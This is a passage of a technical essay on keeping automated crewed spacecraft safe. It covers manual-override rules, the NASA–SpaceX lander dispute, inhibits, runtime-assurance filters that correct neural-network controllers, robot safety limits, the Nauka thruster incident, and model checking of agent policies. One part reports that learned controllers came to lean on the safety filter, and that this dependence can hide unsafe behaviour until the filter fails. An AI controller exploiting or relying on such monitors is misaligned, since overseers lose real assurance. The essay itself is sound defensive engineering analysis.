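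Simple automation has also brought crews home. When a system failed on a Soyuz returning from the space station's sixth expedition, the capsule switched to a ballistic entry, a steeper and cruder descent that needs no precise steering. It landed well short of its target, and the recovery teams did not know exactly where it was, but the crew survived. NASA lists this mode as an example of a backup that works differently from the main system.

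The piloting demonstration in the Artemis II flight plan can establish whether a ship that is working normally handles well enough to meet the Cooper–Harper requirement. It is weak evidence on whether a crew could take over from failing software with little warning, because the pilots know when they will take over and nothing has gone wrong.

### The dispute over SpaceX's lunar lander

SpaceX is building a version of its Starship rocket to carry astronauts from lunar orbit to the surface. In a 10 March 2026 report, the Inspector General found that NASA and SpaceX disagreed on whether the lander was meeting the intent of the manual control rule. ArcaMax quotes the auditors as calling manual control "part of an essential crew survival strategy" and a key element of the lander's certification.

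NASA was tracking the problem as a risk and had recorded a "worsening trend", according to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). The auditors were most worried about timing. If NASA and SpaceX hadn't agreed by the critical design review, when the detailed design is largely fixed, automation might become the only way to land. Changing the design after that would be slow and expensive, which the auditors thought made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver to keep to its schedule.

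The text of the steering rule strongly supports NASA's case. A descent to the Moon is a phase of flight in which the crew can steer, and the rule exempts only launches from Earth. The exception for a catastrophic transition applies only to the override rule, so it wouldn't permit a lander that the crew couldn't steer. NASA's explanation of the steering rule also rules out a lander whose crew could only choose between options from the guidance computer.

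NASA has further reasons to want a crew override during landing. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026) reports slopes of up to 20 degrees near the lunar south pole, while NASA requires the landers to tolerate a tilt of only 8 degrees. Starship is 171 feet tall, so at 8 degrees its top would lean about 24 feet to one side. The auditors warned that it could tip over after touchdown. If the software picked a bad spot, a crew who could see this on their displays would want to move the ship themselves. The Space Review quotes the Inspector General's concern that more automation could "adversely impact the crew's ability to intervene", and that this might lead to the loss of the crew.

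SpaceX evidently believes that its design meets the intent of the manual control rule, and according to The Space Review it has made promises to NASA about manual control. Its detailed reasons are harder to find than NASA's. NASA set a precedent by waiving the rule for Crew Dragon, the SpaceX capsule that takes astronauts to the space station.

An automatic landing is also reasonable on technical grounds, whether or not those are SpaceX's reasons for it. The crew sit near the top of a ship as tall as a 14-storey building and can't easily see the ground underneath it. The engines may also raise enough dust to hide the surface. A pilot would depend on cameras and sensors, much as the software does, and would react more slowly. If the software is very reliable, the table of invented landings applies, and a manual control that the crew use needlessly could lead to deaths.

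This case depends on knowing that the software is very reliable, and Crew Dragon is a weak precedent on that point. SpaceX had flown a cargo version of Dragon for years before carrying astronauts. The auditors noted that Starship's lander will have no comparable record. NASA plans an uncrewed test landing, but one success would provide almost no evidence about rare failures. By the formula above, it couldn't even rule out a 90 per cent failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. An uncrewed landing would also provide no evidence about how well a pilot could fly the ship.

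Manual control would need its own testing. The Space Review reports that in 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, raised a concern that Starship's delays might leave astronauts without enough time or the right facilities to train on the lander's controls. An untrained crew would take over needlessly more often and fly worse when they did. If the controls are fitted too late for the crew to practise, the ship could satisfy the rule without being any safer.

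Blue Origin, which is building the other lander, Blue Moon, hadn't made its key decisions on manual control when the auditors reported, so it may have had more freedom to build manual control in from the start. According to New Space Economy's reading of the audit, NASA staff have worked with the lander companies on subjects including manual control design and hazard detection.

The auditors recommended that NASA review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons before certifying the landers, and NASA agreed. This advice is useful if NASA examines what evidence justified the waiver. Cargo flights could supply that evidence for Dragon, but NASA would have to say what could replace them for Starship.

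NASA had changed its schedule by the time the report came out. Artemis III, originally planned as the first landing, became a 2027 test in Earth orbit, in which Orion will meet one or both landers. The first landing moved to Artemis IV in 2028. The change gives the two sides more time, and the orbital flight could be a chance to try manual flying near another spacecraft. But the orbital flight can't test the last few hundred feet of a descent to the Moon, where the disagreement matters most.

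NASA's Office of Inspector General still described the disagreement as unresolved in a later article, *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon*. According to the audit, Starship's critical design review was expected in August 2026. *NASA’S Human Landing System*, a set of slides from the same year by NASA's lander programme manager, Creech, lists crew-in-the-loop tests among the companies' progress but doesn't mention manual control. The slides also show Blue Origin's critical design review as still to come.

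CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reported in October 2026 that NASA would choose between the landers only after testing made the choice obvious. As of early December, neither NASA nor SpaceX seems to have announced an agreement on manual control. If Starship's design review has gone ahead without an agreement, NASA may have to accept a late redesign, grant a waiver based on far less flight experience than Crew Dragon had, or land the first crew in Blue Moon.

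## What stops an unsafe command at the moment it is given?

A manual override helps only if someone notices the fault in time to use it. A thruster can fire in a fraction of a second, so spacecraft also need a layer that automatically blocks or corrects commands, whoever or whatever sent them. The KAoS guard does this for actions people have named in advance. Most devices in this layer respond instead to physical quantities, such as the position of a switch, the speed of a robot or its distance from a window.

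### Inhibits and separate software

An inhibit is a physical break between an energy source and the device it powers, such as an open switch between a battery and a thruster valve. If three switches in a row must close before the valve gets power, two of them can fail and the thruster still won't fire. Engineers call this two-fault tolerance, and it is the station's usual rule for hazards that could kill someone. For crewed spacecraft in general, NASA's *Human Rated Software Requirements* requires at least single-fault tolerance to catastrophic events.

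NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019) requires a verifiable upstream inhibit even for power connectors, and a second one for connectors above 200 volts or 65 amps. The document also ranks the ways to reduce a hazard. Designing the hazard out comes first, then safety devices, then warnings. Operating procedures, such as a flight rule against touching a live connector, rank last as the weakest protection.

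Inhibits multiply protection only if they fail independently. Suppose each of three switches has a one-in-1,000 chance of closing by mistake during a mission. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three close is one in a billion. But if one program commands all three and has a one-in-10,000 chance of wrongly closing them all, the risk is about one in 10,000. NASA therefore has its analysts check that software doesn't undermine the independence of the inhibits.

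NASA's *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements* requires that no single software event or action be able to start an identified hazard. It also requires software to check that the prerequisites for a safety-critical command are met, and to reject out-of-sequence commands that would create a hazard. These checks could catch the two-valve problem, which a guard that checks one action at a time would miss. If the software rejected any command to open the outer valve while the inner one was open, it would prevent the venting even if nobody had defined "venting" as an action.

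Extra copies of a program protect against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program, because every copy given the same data will fail in the same way. NASA has each project determine from its safety analysis whether the backup should be similar to the main system or different. Orion uses a different, independently written backup. Writing a separate backup is expensive, and two teams working from the same faulty requirement can still make the same error.

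### Keeping a safe action available

An open inhibit stops a thruster completely, so it doesn't suit a robot that has to fly around people. Runtime assurance leaves the thrusters working, checks each command during operation and replaces any that would break a safety limit. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitor as a filter that deals only with safety and sits between the vehicle and the main controller, which performs the task. The main controller can be a person, a conventional program or a neural network too complicated to verify fully.

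Engineers first describe the vehicle's state, x, which might include its position, speed, temperature and battery charge. For each of M limits they write a function h that gives the remaining margin, so that h is positive when there is room to spare and negative once the vehicle has broken the limit. The safe set is then

S = {x : h₁(x) ≥ 0, …, h_M(x) ≥ 0}.

The safety margin has to account for velocity as well as distance. A robot one centimetre from an astronaut and closing at 0.3 m/s hasn't hit anyone yet, but it can no longer avoid a collision. Engineers therefore have to restrict the set of allowed states to those from which a safe action will always remain available. They can calculate this smaller set before the flight, or have the filter repeatedly simulate what the backup controller would do from the current state.

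A switching filter forwards the main controller's command as long as the predicted path stays in the safe set. Otherwise it hands control to a simpler backup that engineers have verified. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) gives an example in which the filter takes over from an aggressive controller and steers a satellite onto an elliptical path around the spacecraft it is inspecting, where it can stay without using fuel or colliding. Many spacecraft already have a cruder version called safe mode, in which a faulty craft charges its solar panels and tries to contact the ground. Safe mode protects the craft but interrupts the mission.

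The other common design makes the smallest correction that keeps the vehicle safe. If u_des is the command that the main controller wants, the filter looks for the command u that

minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to dhᵢ/dt + α(hᵢ) ≥ 0 for every limit i.

Here dhᵢ/dt is the rate at which a margin changes, which depends on the command, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when the margin is zero. Far from a limit, α is large and the margin may shrink quickly, but the permitted rate falls as the vehicle nears the limit. When the margin reaches zero, the condition becomes dhᵢ/dt ≥ 0, so the margin can't shrink further. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as Nagumo's condition, a standard mathematical test for whether a system can leave a set. If the vehicle starts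 in the safe set and every command satisfies the condition, the vehicle never leaves the set.

### A robot half a metre from an astronaut

In this invented example, a robot is flying towards an astronaut who is holding still 0.5 m away. It can brake at 0.1 m/s². With d for the distance, v for the speed and a for the braking, the robot needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so its margin is

h = d − v²/(2a).

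The margin is zero when v = √(2ad) = √(2 × 0.1 × 0.5), which is about 0.32 m/s. At any higher speed, the robot can't stop in time. If its sensors and computer take 0.2 seconds to react, the robot also covers 0.2v metres before it starts to brake, and the highest safe speed falls to about 0.30 m/s.

Now suppose that the robot is moving at 0.2 m/s and its planner asks for an acceleration of 0.08 m/s² towards the astronaut. Ignoring the delay, the robot needs 0.2 m to stop, so the margin is 0.3 m. If engineers choose α(h) = h per second, the condition for the smallest correction works out as

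u ≤ a(h/v − 1) = 0.1 × (0.3/0.2 − 1) = 0.05 m/s².

The filter cuts the acceleration from 0.08 to 0.05. As the robot gets closer, the filter permits less acceleration, then brakes gently, and brakes fully when no margin is left. A switching filter would pass the original command, because 0.2 seconds later the robot would need 0.23 m to stop and still have 0.46 m left. It would intervene only at the last moment, with full braking. Both designs are safe in theory, but an astronaut would surely prefer to work beside a robot that brakes gradually.

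### The STARS programme

Hobbs and colleagues built filters of both designs in the Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space programme (STARS), a three-year US Air Force Research Laboratory project on uncrewed satellites that inspect other spacecraft. Neural networks trained by trial and error controlled the satellites, and the filter kept them within their limits. All testing took place in simulation or in laboratories on the ground.

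The team designed the filter to enforce 14 limits at once. The 11 that the paper lists include keeping clear of other satellites, slowing down on approach, keeping sensitive instruments away from the Sun and keeping enough battery charge. One limit, which covers total loss of power, restricts the satellite to paths on which it would drift for an extended period without hitting anything if its thrusters never worked again. A limit on total fuel use didn't fit the smallest-correction method, so a switching filter enforced it.

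An operator supervises through a prototype screen, and can drag the limits into order of priority, type in values and turn individual limits on or off. Each limit has a help card with a diagram explaining its numbers, and a mock-up of a timeline shows when the filter intervened and why. In the laboratory, changes made on the screen reached the filter in real time.

This is convenient for an inspection mission whose needs change, but a mistaken click could remove a safety limit. On a crewed ship, turning off a limit would probably count as an operator override, for which NASA's software rules require at least two independent actions. Some limits, such as the one on speed near astronauts, shouldn't have an off switch in that window. The crew would usually still need a way to override the whole filter, as NASA requires for high-level software.

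The neural networks and most versions of the filter took well under 2 milliseconds in the slowest run observed on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors. Hobbs and colleagues consider that fast enough for a controller that updates ten times a second. The filter needed less time when the main controller's commands were already safe. These measurements don't prove that the filter can never take longer.

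Small drones then flew as if they were satellites in orbit, and the system stayed within its limits and on task despite disturbances. In a separate test at Georgia Tech, a person used a joystick to steer a platform's laser pointer, which represented a sensor, and the filter kept the pointer out of a forbidden cone. This supports the claim that a filter can protect against any main controller, including a human. The team deferred its study of how well operators understand the screen.

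Neural networks trained with the filter switched on came to depend on it in risky situations, unless the training penalised them each time it intervened. A network that depends on the filter may look very safe until the filter fails. Counting the filter's interventions in flight would give the crew some warning, since a main controller that needs constant correction isn't working well even if nothing has gone wrong.

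### How Astrobee and Robonaut 2 were limited

The station's own robots have relied on simpler protection. Alexandrov and colleagues decided early in Astrobee's design never to use software to control a safety hazard. They made the robot "light, slow, and soft", with a mass of about 10 kg, so that even a badly programmed one couldn't do catastrophic damage to the station. NASA therefore doesn't treat Astrobee's software as safety-critical, so visiting scientists can change it with far less paperwork.

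A separate sensor measures the speed of the Astrobee robot and cuts off its propulsion above 50 cm/s. Engineers based this limit on crash tests of the bumpers, in which impacts at up to 53 cm/s produced less than 556 newtons of force. An astronaut exerts about that much when pushing off from a surface, and the innermost pane of a station window can withstand it. If the cutoff failed and Astrobee hit a window at its physical maximum of 2.1 m/s, the force could crack that pane but not the two panes that hold the air in. The cutoff therefore mainly protects the robot's mission, while the crew's safety depends on the robot's mass, weak thrusters and padding.

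Astrobee couldn't rely on braking alone. Its engineers asked for a maximum thrust of 0.6 newtons. With that thrust, a 10 kg robot would slow at only 0.06 m/s² and need about two metres to stop from 50 cm/s. When Astrobee detects that it is going too fast, or its position estimate becomes unreliable, it stops thrusting and drifts. Braking based on a wrong estimate of its motion could make things worse, and a drifting Astrobee moves gently enough to bump into things safely.

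Astrobee's location limits are set in software, which rejects a planned path that comes too close to a forbidden zone. The robot can also map obstacles with a depth camera, but operators don't use this function on the station, partly because it takes too much computing. Instead, they check that the path is clear before the robot moves.

Robonaut 2, a humanoid robot that NASA switched on aboard the station in 2011, needed more elaborate controls because it has powerful arms and works with tools. *Robonaut 2 on the International Space Station* (Ahlstrom, Diftler and colleagues) describes two independent systems that monitored the force the robot exerted. One used force sensors in the shoulders, and the other calculated torque from sensors in each joint. Tests confirmed that either could fail without affecting the other. Processors in the robot's chest ran the checks, so a lost radio link or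 a crashed laptop didn't disable them.

For work with tools, the engineers added a mode that slows the arms so that a dropped tool or an accidental knock wouldn't be dangerous. A second controller originally compared each command from the ground with an approved list, but the engineers automated this check with a program called Sentinel. Sentinel works much like a policy guard that prohibits every command not explicitly allowed.

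When the robot got climbing legs, its designers limited its momentum (mass times speed). NASA's *ISS Mobility Upgrade* explains that a speed limit would have slowed the light limbs unnecessarily. But a 2 kg hand moving at 1 m/s has the same momentum as 20 kg of robot moving at 0.1 m/s, and ten times the kinetic energy, so a momentum limit alone could still let a light limb hit someone hard. NASA added separate monitoring for steady and crushing forces, and certified the protection against excessive force as two-fault tolerant. The protection against accidental gripper release tolerates only one fault.

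Limiting where the arms may reach was harder, because speed-controlled robots need a different method from force-controlled ones. NASA's *Advanced Humanoid Robotic Interface & Control* lists a patent for each method.

Even the safe way to switch off depends on the situation. The robot's arms have brakes that hold them still when the power fails, so they don't drift into someone. The legs have no brakes, so if the robot is halfway through a hatch in an emergency, an astronaut can bump it on purpose to shut off the motors and then push aside the legs, which would block the exit if they were locked.

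### When the filter has the wrong facts

The mathematical guarantee applies only if the equations match the real vehicle, which may be heavier than they assume or in a different position. The table shows what happens if the invented robot from earlier, with its 0.2-second delay, flies at its supposed limit of 0.30 m/s when one of the assumptions is false.

| What is really true | Highest speed that would have been safe | Closing speed when they touch |
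|---|---|---|
| The astronaut is 0.4 m away, not 0.5 m | 0.26 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
| The brakes are a third weaker | 0.25 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Both of these | 0.22 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| The astronaut is drifting towards the robot at 0.2 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.41 m/s |

Braking that is a third weaker is quite plausible, because a load half the robot's own mass reduces its deceleration by a third. Astrobee's mass changes from one job to the next because it flies with two to four batteries and up to three payloads.

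Engineers can build in a margin by assuming the worst credible values. Flying at 0.22 m/s would cover the first three rows of the table, but the robot would be slower. Hobbs and colleagues report a filter that withstands disturbances missing from its model, as long as they stay within a known bound. Someone still has to choose that bound, and a complete sensor failure will exceed it.

Sharing sensors between the planner and the filter is a worse mistake than choosing a slightly wrong number, because one bad position estimate can make the planner issue a dangerous command and the filter approve it. Astrobee's separate speed sensor and Robonaut's two ways of measuring force avoid this problem. For a filter used near people, a second source of measurements is probably more valuable than more sophisticated mathematics.

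At 0.15 m/s the robot would stop just as the drifting astronaut reached it, so "safe" in that row means only that the robot is no longer moving when they touch. To avoid contact it would have to back away, and it may have a wall behind it. Alexandrov and colleagues faced this problem with Astrobee. Astronauts are much faster than the robot and could hurt themselves by running into it, for instance if a corner struck the edge of an eye socket. The engineers found no practical design that would prevent this, so they rounded and padded the robot and took steps to make the crew aware of it. The station programme formally accepted the remaining risk.

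A filter can also have no safe command left because its limits conflict. For example, a satellite may need to turn towards the Sun to charge its battery, but the only attitude that allows charging would blind a sensor. The minimisation then has no solution, and the vehicle needs a rule for which limit to give up first. The order of priority in the STARS window could serve as that rule. On a crewed ship, engineers should settle the order before the flight, for the same reason that controllers write flight rules.

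The guarantee also assumes that the vehicle starts in the safe set. An astronaut who shoves a robot towards a colleague can instantly take it out of that set. With a suitable α, the condition then requires the margin to grow again. This helps if the thrusters are strong enough, but a robot that can brake at only 0.1 m/s² may hit the colleague first.

### Nauka and software that fails by acting

The station had a case of an unsafe command on 29 July 2021, a few hours after the Russian laboratory module Nauka docked. Nauka's thrusters began to fire without warning, as if to move it away from the station. They overpowered the station's normal orientation control and turned the whole complex, with seven people aboard, through about one and a half revolutions. Controllers countered them with thrusters on another Russian module and a docked cargo ship. They couldn't order Nauka to stop because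 the station was out of range of the Russian ground stations that could command the module.

Vladimir Solovyov, who directed flights for the Russian segment, blamed a brief software failure that had wrongly carried out a command to withdraw. Moving away is sensible when an approach goes wrong, but dangerous once the module is attached. A filter that still listed Nauka as flying free would have approved the command. Checking first whether the docking latches were closed might have caught the error. A switch that cut power to the thruster valves on docking would have been better, because it wouldn't have depended on the same software correctly registering that the module had docked.

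Even a good filter on the station's main computers could not have stopped Nauka's thrusters from firing, because the module's own computers controlled them. Anyone installing a central filter therefore has to trace every route by which a command can reach an engine, including routes through a partner's module that docked the same day.

Software more often fails by producing wrong output than by stopping. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which investigates technical problems across the agency, studied 55 aerospace software failures and found that in about 85 per cent the software produced wrong output rather than none. A backup that takes over only when the main computer stops producing output would have missed most of these failures, and comparing the outputs of identical computers wouldn't have helped much either.

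Runtime assurance is better suited to this pattern because it checks the output itself, but it can catch a wrong command only if the command would break a written limit. An agent that sent a robot to the wrong module at a safe speed would pass every check in this layer. An agent that did nothing about a fire would also pass, because a robot hovering in place stays well inside its safe set.

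## Can the rules be tested by simulation or proof before flight?

A crew that depends on safety policies needs to know whether the rules are consistent with one another, whether the agent obeys them, and whether they are the right rules. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, a rule that forbids a robot ever to move is consistent and easy to obey, but it is the wrong rule for a robot that may need to reach a fire.

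KAoS's conflict detection checks only whether the rules are consistent with each other. Engineers can check whether the agent obeys the rules by running it many times or by proving properties of its program. To judge whether the rules are right, they also need to know how the crew actually works, which often differs from the procedures.

### A simulated day on the space station

Planning tools usually treat a job as a list of steps. The Brahms simulator also represents where people and tools are, who talks to whom and what interrupts them. In *Human-Agent Teamwork and Adjustable Autonomy in Practice*, Sierhuis, Bradshaw and colleagues compare the older list-of-steps approach to medical software that reasons about a diagnosis but has no model of how a doctor examines a patient.

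Each Brahms agent has beliefs, which may be false, and rules that start an activity when the agent holds certain beliefs. Activities take time and happen in a particular place. Agents also belong to groups and share the group's habits, so a breakfast routine written once can apply to every simulated member of the station's crew.

Acquisti, Sierhuis and colleagues, in *Agent Based Modeling of Collaboration and Work Practices*, modelled a day aboard the space station using the plan for 7 May 2001, when three people lived there. They studied procedures, flight rules, ship's logs, debriefings and videos, and checked their interpretation with astronauts, trainers and flight controllers. The plan was tight, with the commander given half an hour from 09:50 to replace the urine receptacle in the toilet, followed immediately by 40 minutes of work on the life-support system.

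An activity that overran could push another off the day's plan, because the station's main planning rule was "Thou shalt not replan". With a few exceptions, such as unacceptable failures, the crew skipped any activity they couldn't do at its scheduled time, and planners rescheduled it later.

Acquisti and colleagues list several ways in which the crew departed from the official plan:

| What the plan or procedure called for | What the crew did | Reason |
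|---|---|---|
| Refer to the written procedure in an emergency | Relied on training and memory | Procedures were unclear or hard to get at |
| Talk between modules over the internal audio system | Moved to the other module to talk | Noise on the system |
| Upload medical data after exercise or an experiment | Rarely uploaded it | Shared equipment wasn't always free |
| Use the tools that the procedure named | Had to look for them first | The inventory wasn't always reliable |
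| Record items with a bar-code reader | Rarely used the reader | The inventory wasn't always reliable |

Safety policies based on the procedures alone will contain these errors. If a policy lets software fight a fire only when no astronaut has opened the fire procedure on a laptop, a crew working from memory would never open it, and the software might start shutting equipment down around them. A required warning over the audio system could go unheard in a noisy module. A policy that lets a robot clean a module whenever the timetable shows it empty would let the robot in among people who were running late.

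The simulation can also trace how small departures add up. An astronaut who prefers to read a procedure on paper has to float to the printer, and may have to refill it. But the researchers programmed many of the habits themselves, including changing modules to talk, so the model is more useful for working out the consequences of known habits than for discovering new ones. They had no observer aboard, and they acknowledge that their simulated astronauts couldn't invent a solution to an unexpected problem without help from the ground. A model like this can reveal that a rule fails during routine work, but it provides much weaker evidence about emergencies in which people improvise.

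### Adding policies and people

Smets and colleagues planned tests for MECA, the European crew-assistant project, along two scales, fidelity and realism. Fidelity is how fully a test represents the relevant rules and dependencies within the team. Realism ranges from a virtual environment to a real one, ultimately the Moon or Mars. Earlier MECA trials had real people work with simulated agents, once in a virtual landscape and once on volcanic ground.

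The new plan took the opposite approach, starting with a Brahms simulation of everyone, adding KAoS policies to raise the fidelity, and later replacing some of the simulated astronauts with people. This order makes sense because simulated runs are cheap and an experimenter can make a simulated colleague faint at a chosen moment. People are slower and harder to recruit, but they can do things that no programmer anticipated. Brahms can finish a scenario of several hours in seconds, so the student developers added an agent solely to slow the simulation to real time.

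In 2010, Smets and colleagues reported a pilot that connected Brahms to KAoS through a gateway. When a simulated agent is about to act, its software sends the gateway a description of the action. The gateway translates the description into KAoS's vocabulary, gets a decision and any obligations, and translates them back. A separate program generates the KAoS ontology from the Brahms model, which keeps the two vocabularies consistent when the model changes.

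The story continues after Benny's suit failure, with a rover carrying him and Brenda to the habitat when news arrives of a crater on the route. One policy requires the rover to halt when it receives potentially hazardous information, and another forbids it to drive through a crater deeper than a set limit. The actors may disobey either policy. If the rover doesn't halt, it receives the detour too late and crashes. If it halts, it asks its passengers whether to take the detour, and if Brenda refuses, it drives on and crashes.

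The pilot showed that the link works and that obeying or ignoring a policy can change how a simulated mission ends. Building the link also exposed a flaw in the rule language. De Rijk and colleagues found that KAoS could impose this kind of obligation only on a whole class of agents, so under the rule about beeping before moving, one robot about to move would have obliged every robot to beep. Engineers could avoid this by writing a separate rule for each robot. Reviewers can easily miss an error like this because the rule looks right in English.

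A single scripted case can't show whether the policies are good. In the students' script, the crater was always real, the route planner could return only the routes written for the scenario, and Herman, in the habitat, always answered if the passengers didn't. The students let passengers override the rover because people might understand the situation better than it did, but an override always ended in a crash. To test whether the override is worth having, they would have needed runs in which the report of a crater was wrong or the detour took longer than Benny could survive.

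*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) describes a newer prototype with two scenarios, one based on a real false alarm about ammonia on the space station. That scenario is more useful because it tests whether a team can avoid overreacting, which a scenario with a real crater can't. But two scenarios are still a tiny sample of what can happen on a ship.

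### Counting the situations

Suppose a set of policies depends on 30 conditions, each of which is either true or false. Six might record whether each crew member is awake, ten whether each hatch is open, eight whether each smoke detector is sounding, and six whether each radio works. If the conditions are independent, the number of situations is

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824.

At one test per second, trying them all would take 34 years, and every extra condition would double the time.

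Nobody has to test every situation to find a fault that depends on only a few conditions. If a fault appears whenever k particular conditions have the wrong values, it affects one situation in 2ᵏ. The formula used earlier for test landings then gives the number of random tests needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once:

| Conditions that must coincide | Share of situations affected | Random tests needed |
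|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 95 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 3.1 million |

Well-chosen tests find faults more efficiently than random ones. Eight tests are enough to cover every combination of values for any two of the 30 conditions, so faults that depend on only one or two conditions can be found quickly. The dangerous faults that remain are those that appear only when several conditions occur together, and serious accidents often involve several failures at once.

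The order of events makes the problem much worse. If any of the 30 conditions can change at each of ten steps, a single starting point can lead to 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, sequences.

### How model checking works

Model checking automatically examines every situation in a simplified model of a system. Engineers first describe the system as a set of states and the steps that can lead from one to another. They then write the requirement in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.

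The checker begins at the starting state and follows every possible step. It records the states it has visited so that it doesn't explore them twice. If it reaches a state that breaks the requirement, it prints the steps that led there, which engineers call a counterexample. If it runs out of new states without finding a violation, the requirement holds for the whole model. For a requirement that something must eventually happen, the checker also looks for ways the system could run forever without it happening.

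Here is an invented case with an airlock that has a separate program for each door. Each program waits for a request, checks that the other door is closed, and then opens its own. A program can therefore be waiting, ready to open or open, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 states for the pair. The requirement is

always not (inner door open and outer door open).

The checker finds a four-step counterexample. The inner door's program checks the outer door, the outer door's program checks the inner door, the inner door opens, and then the outer door opens. Both checks were correct when the programs made them. Tests that operated one door at a time would never reveal this fault.

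Engineers could fix it by letting a program begin its check only while the other program is waiting. The checker would then reach five of the nine states, none with both doors open, and further testing of this small model could add nothing.

### A rover that follows an astronaut

In *Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations*, Webster, Dennis and colleagues applied the method to a Brahms model of one astronaut and one rover at an outpost. The astronaut may build things, survey rocks, ask to be filmed, go in or out of the habitat, or send the rover away. The rover has to detect each change and switch to the right job. A translation program converted the Brahms model into the input language of SPIN, an established model checker.

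Every property that they report held:

| Requirement | States | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The astronaut eventually takes up each of six activities | 440,960 | 3.2 GB | 12 s |
| If the astronaut doesn't need the rover, it eventually surveys alone | 1,348,495 | 9.4 GB | 38 s |
| If the astronaut plans to build, the rover eventually plans to help | 1,160,503 | 8.1 GB | 32 s |
| If the astronaut decides to leave the habitat, the rover eventually streams video | 1,498,157 | 10.4 GB | 70 s |
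| If the astronaut is in the habitat, the rover eventually plans to monitor it | 1,105,121 | 7.8 GB | 30 s |

The row about the astronaut's six activities was a check on the model itself. If the simulated astronaut had never left the habitat, the requirement to film the exit would have been met only because there was no exit to film.

In the simulation, the astronaut takes up each activity with a probability of 25 per cent. Webster and colleagues point out that the exact figure doesn't affect the checker's results, unless it is 0 or 100, because the checker explores every possible choice. It will find a one-in-a-million failure as readily as a common one, but its results don't show how likely a failure is.

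These proofs are weaker than the table may suggest. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a rover that started filming an hour after the astronaut went through the airlock would meet the requirement. The formulas also refer to the rover's beliefs and goals, so a rover that believes it is streaming video satisfies the formula even if dust covers the lens. Webster and colleagues proved only that the rover's decisions follow the astronaut's, in a model where the rover detects a change of plan with certainty.

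### What abstraction leaves out

The first version of the rover model covered a 12-hour working day and was too complex to check in a reasonable time, so Webster and colleagues cut the day to five hours. They argue that the other seven hours only repeated the same choices. The cut is reasonable for a model of how the rover responds, but it would be a bad one if the model included battery charge or fatigue, because those failures would come late in the day.

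Leaving out detail in this way is called abstraction, and model checking is rarely practical without it. The longest check above used about 7 kilobytes of memory per state. At that rate, a billion states would need about 7.5 terabytes. If only five of the 30 conditions matter to a rule about a hatch, engineers can check that rule in 32 situations.

The danger is that one of the other 25 conditions may matter after all. Suppose engineers leave out the radios because the hatch rule doesn't mention them. If the software gets each astronaut's position by radio, a broken radio could make it close the hatch on somebody. Engineers can guard against this by keeping the uncertain part in the model but letting it take any value at any time. If the software never closes the hatch on anyone, even when the reported positions are arbitrary, the result also holds when a radio is broken. However, the checker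 will also produce false alarms, which are counterexamples that couldn't happen on the real ship, and someone has to rule out each one by adding detail back to the model.

Some simplifications in a model are easy to overlook. The repaired airlock is safe in the model because each program checks the other and becomes ready in a single step. On real computers this takes a little time, so the old fault may return if both programs start within a few microseconds of each other.

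Engineers can also reduce the number of situations to check by dividing the ship into parts and giving each part a contract, which states what the part guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. If the 30 conditions split evenly among three modules, engineers have 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 situations to check instead of about a billion. They must then show that the modules' guarantees satisfy one another's assumptions. The method doesn't help with unwritten assumptions, such as the assumption that a module is flying free whenever its thrusters fire.

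### How NASA chose to check Gateway's timelines

Badger (2026) writes in *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems* that spacecraft test campaigns usually cover the planned uses and a limited number of unusual cases. NASA wanted more than this for Gateway's Vehicle Systems Manager, which would often run without supervision. It would receive timelines of tasks from the ground, with branches and responses to events.

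Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to check a timeline before sending it. Model checking would cover every state, but the timelines were so complex that the number of states could become unmanageable. Running the real flight software in a test facility would be very realistic, but the facility runs only at real-time speed or a small multiple of it. At real-time speed, 3,000 runs of a 21-day timeline would take more than 170 years. They chose a simpler simulation that jumps from one event to the next, and added a few runs on the flight software.

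Each simulated run draws start times, durations, resource use and command failures from probability distributions. Engineers can give extra weight to rare cases that worry them. A program called R2U2 then checks the resulting events against contracts written in a temporal logic with time limits. A contract can therefore require the camera to start within ten seconds, whereas "eventually" would allow any delay.

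This is a sensible compromise, but it gives up the main advantage of model checking, because finding no violations tells engineers only about the sampled runs. The result also depends on the distributions, which will make double failures look too rare if engineers treat failures with a shared cause as independent.

Monitoring in flight could still catch some of the faults that the runs miss, though it is better to find them on the ground. R2U2 works on streams of telemetry, so it could in principle keep checking the same contracts aboard the spacecraft. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, propose combining staged ground tests with in-flight monitoring for AI-controlled spacecraft, and try the idea on a learned controller that points a spacecraft.

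### A proof that doesn't count situations

If a rule is simple enough, a general proof can cover any number of situations. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for a repair robot at an uncrewed lunar outpost. The robot's plans come from an AI model, which the paper treats as untrusted. Under the rule, the robot may act on assumptions when it can undo the action, but it must verify every precondition before doing something irreversible, such as pulling a power module out of a live unit, which ruins the connector.

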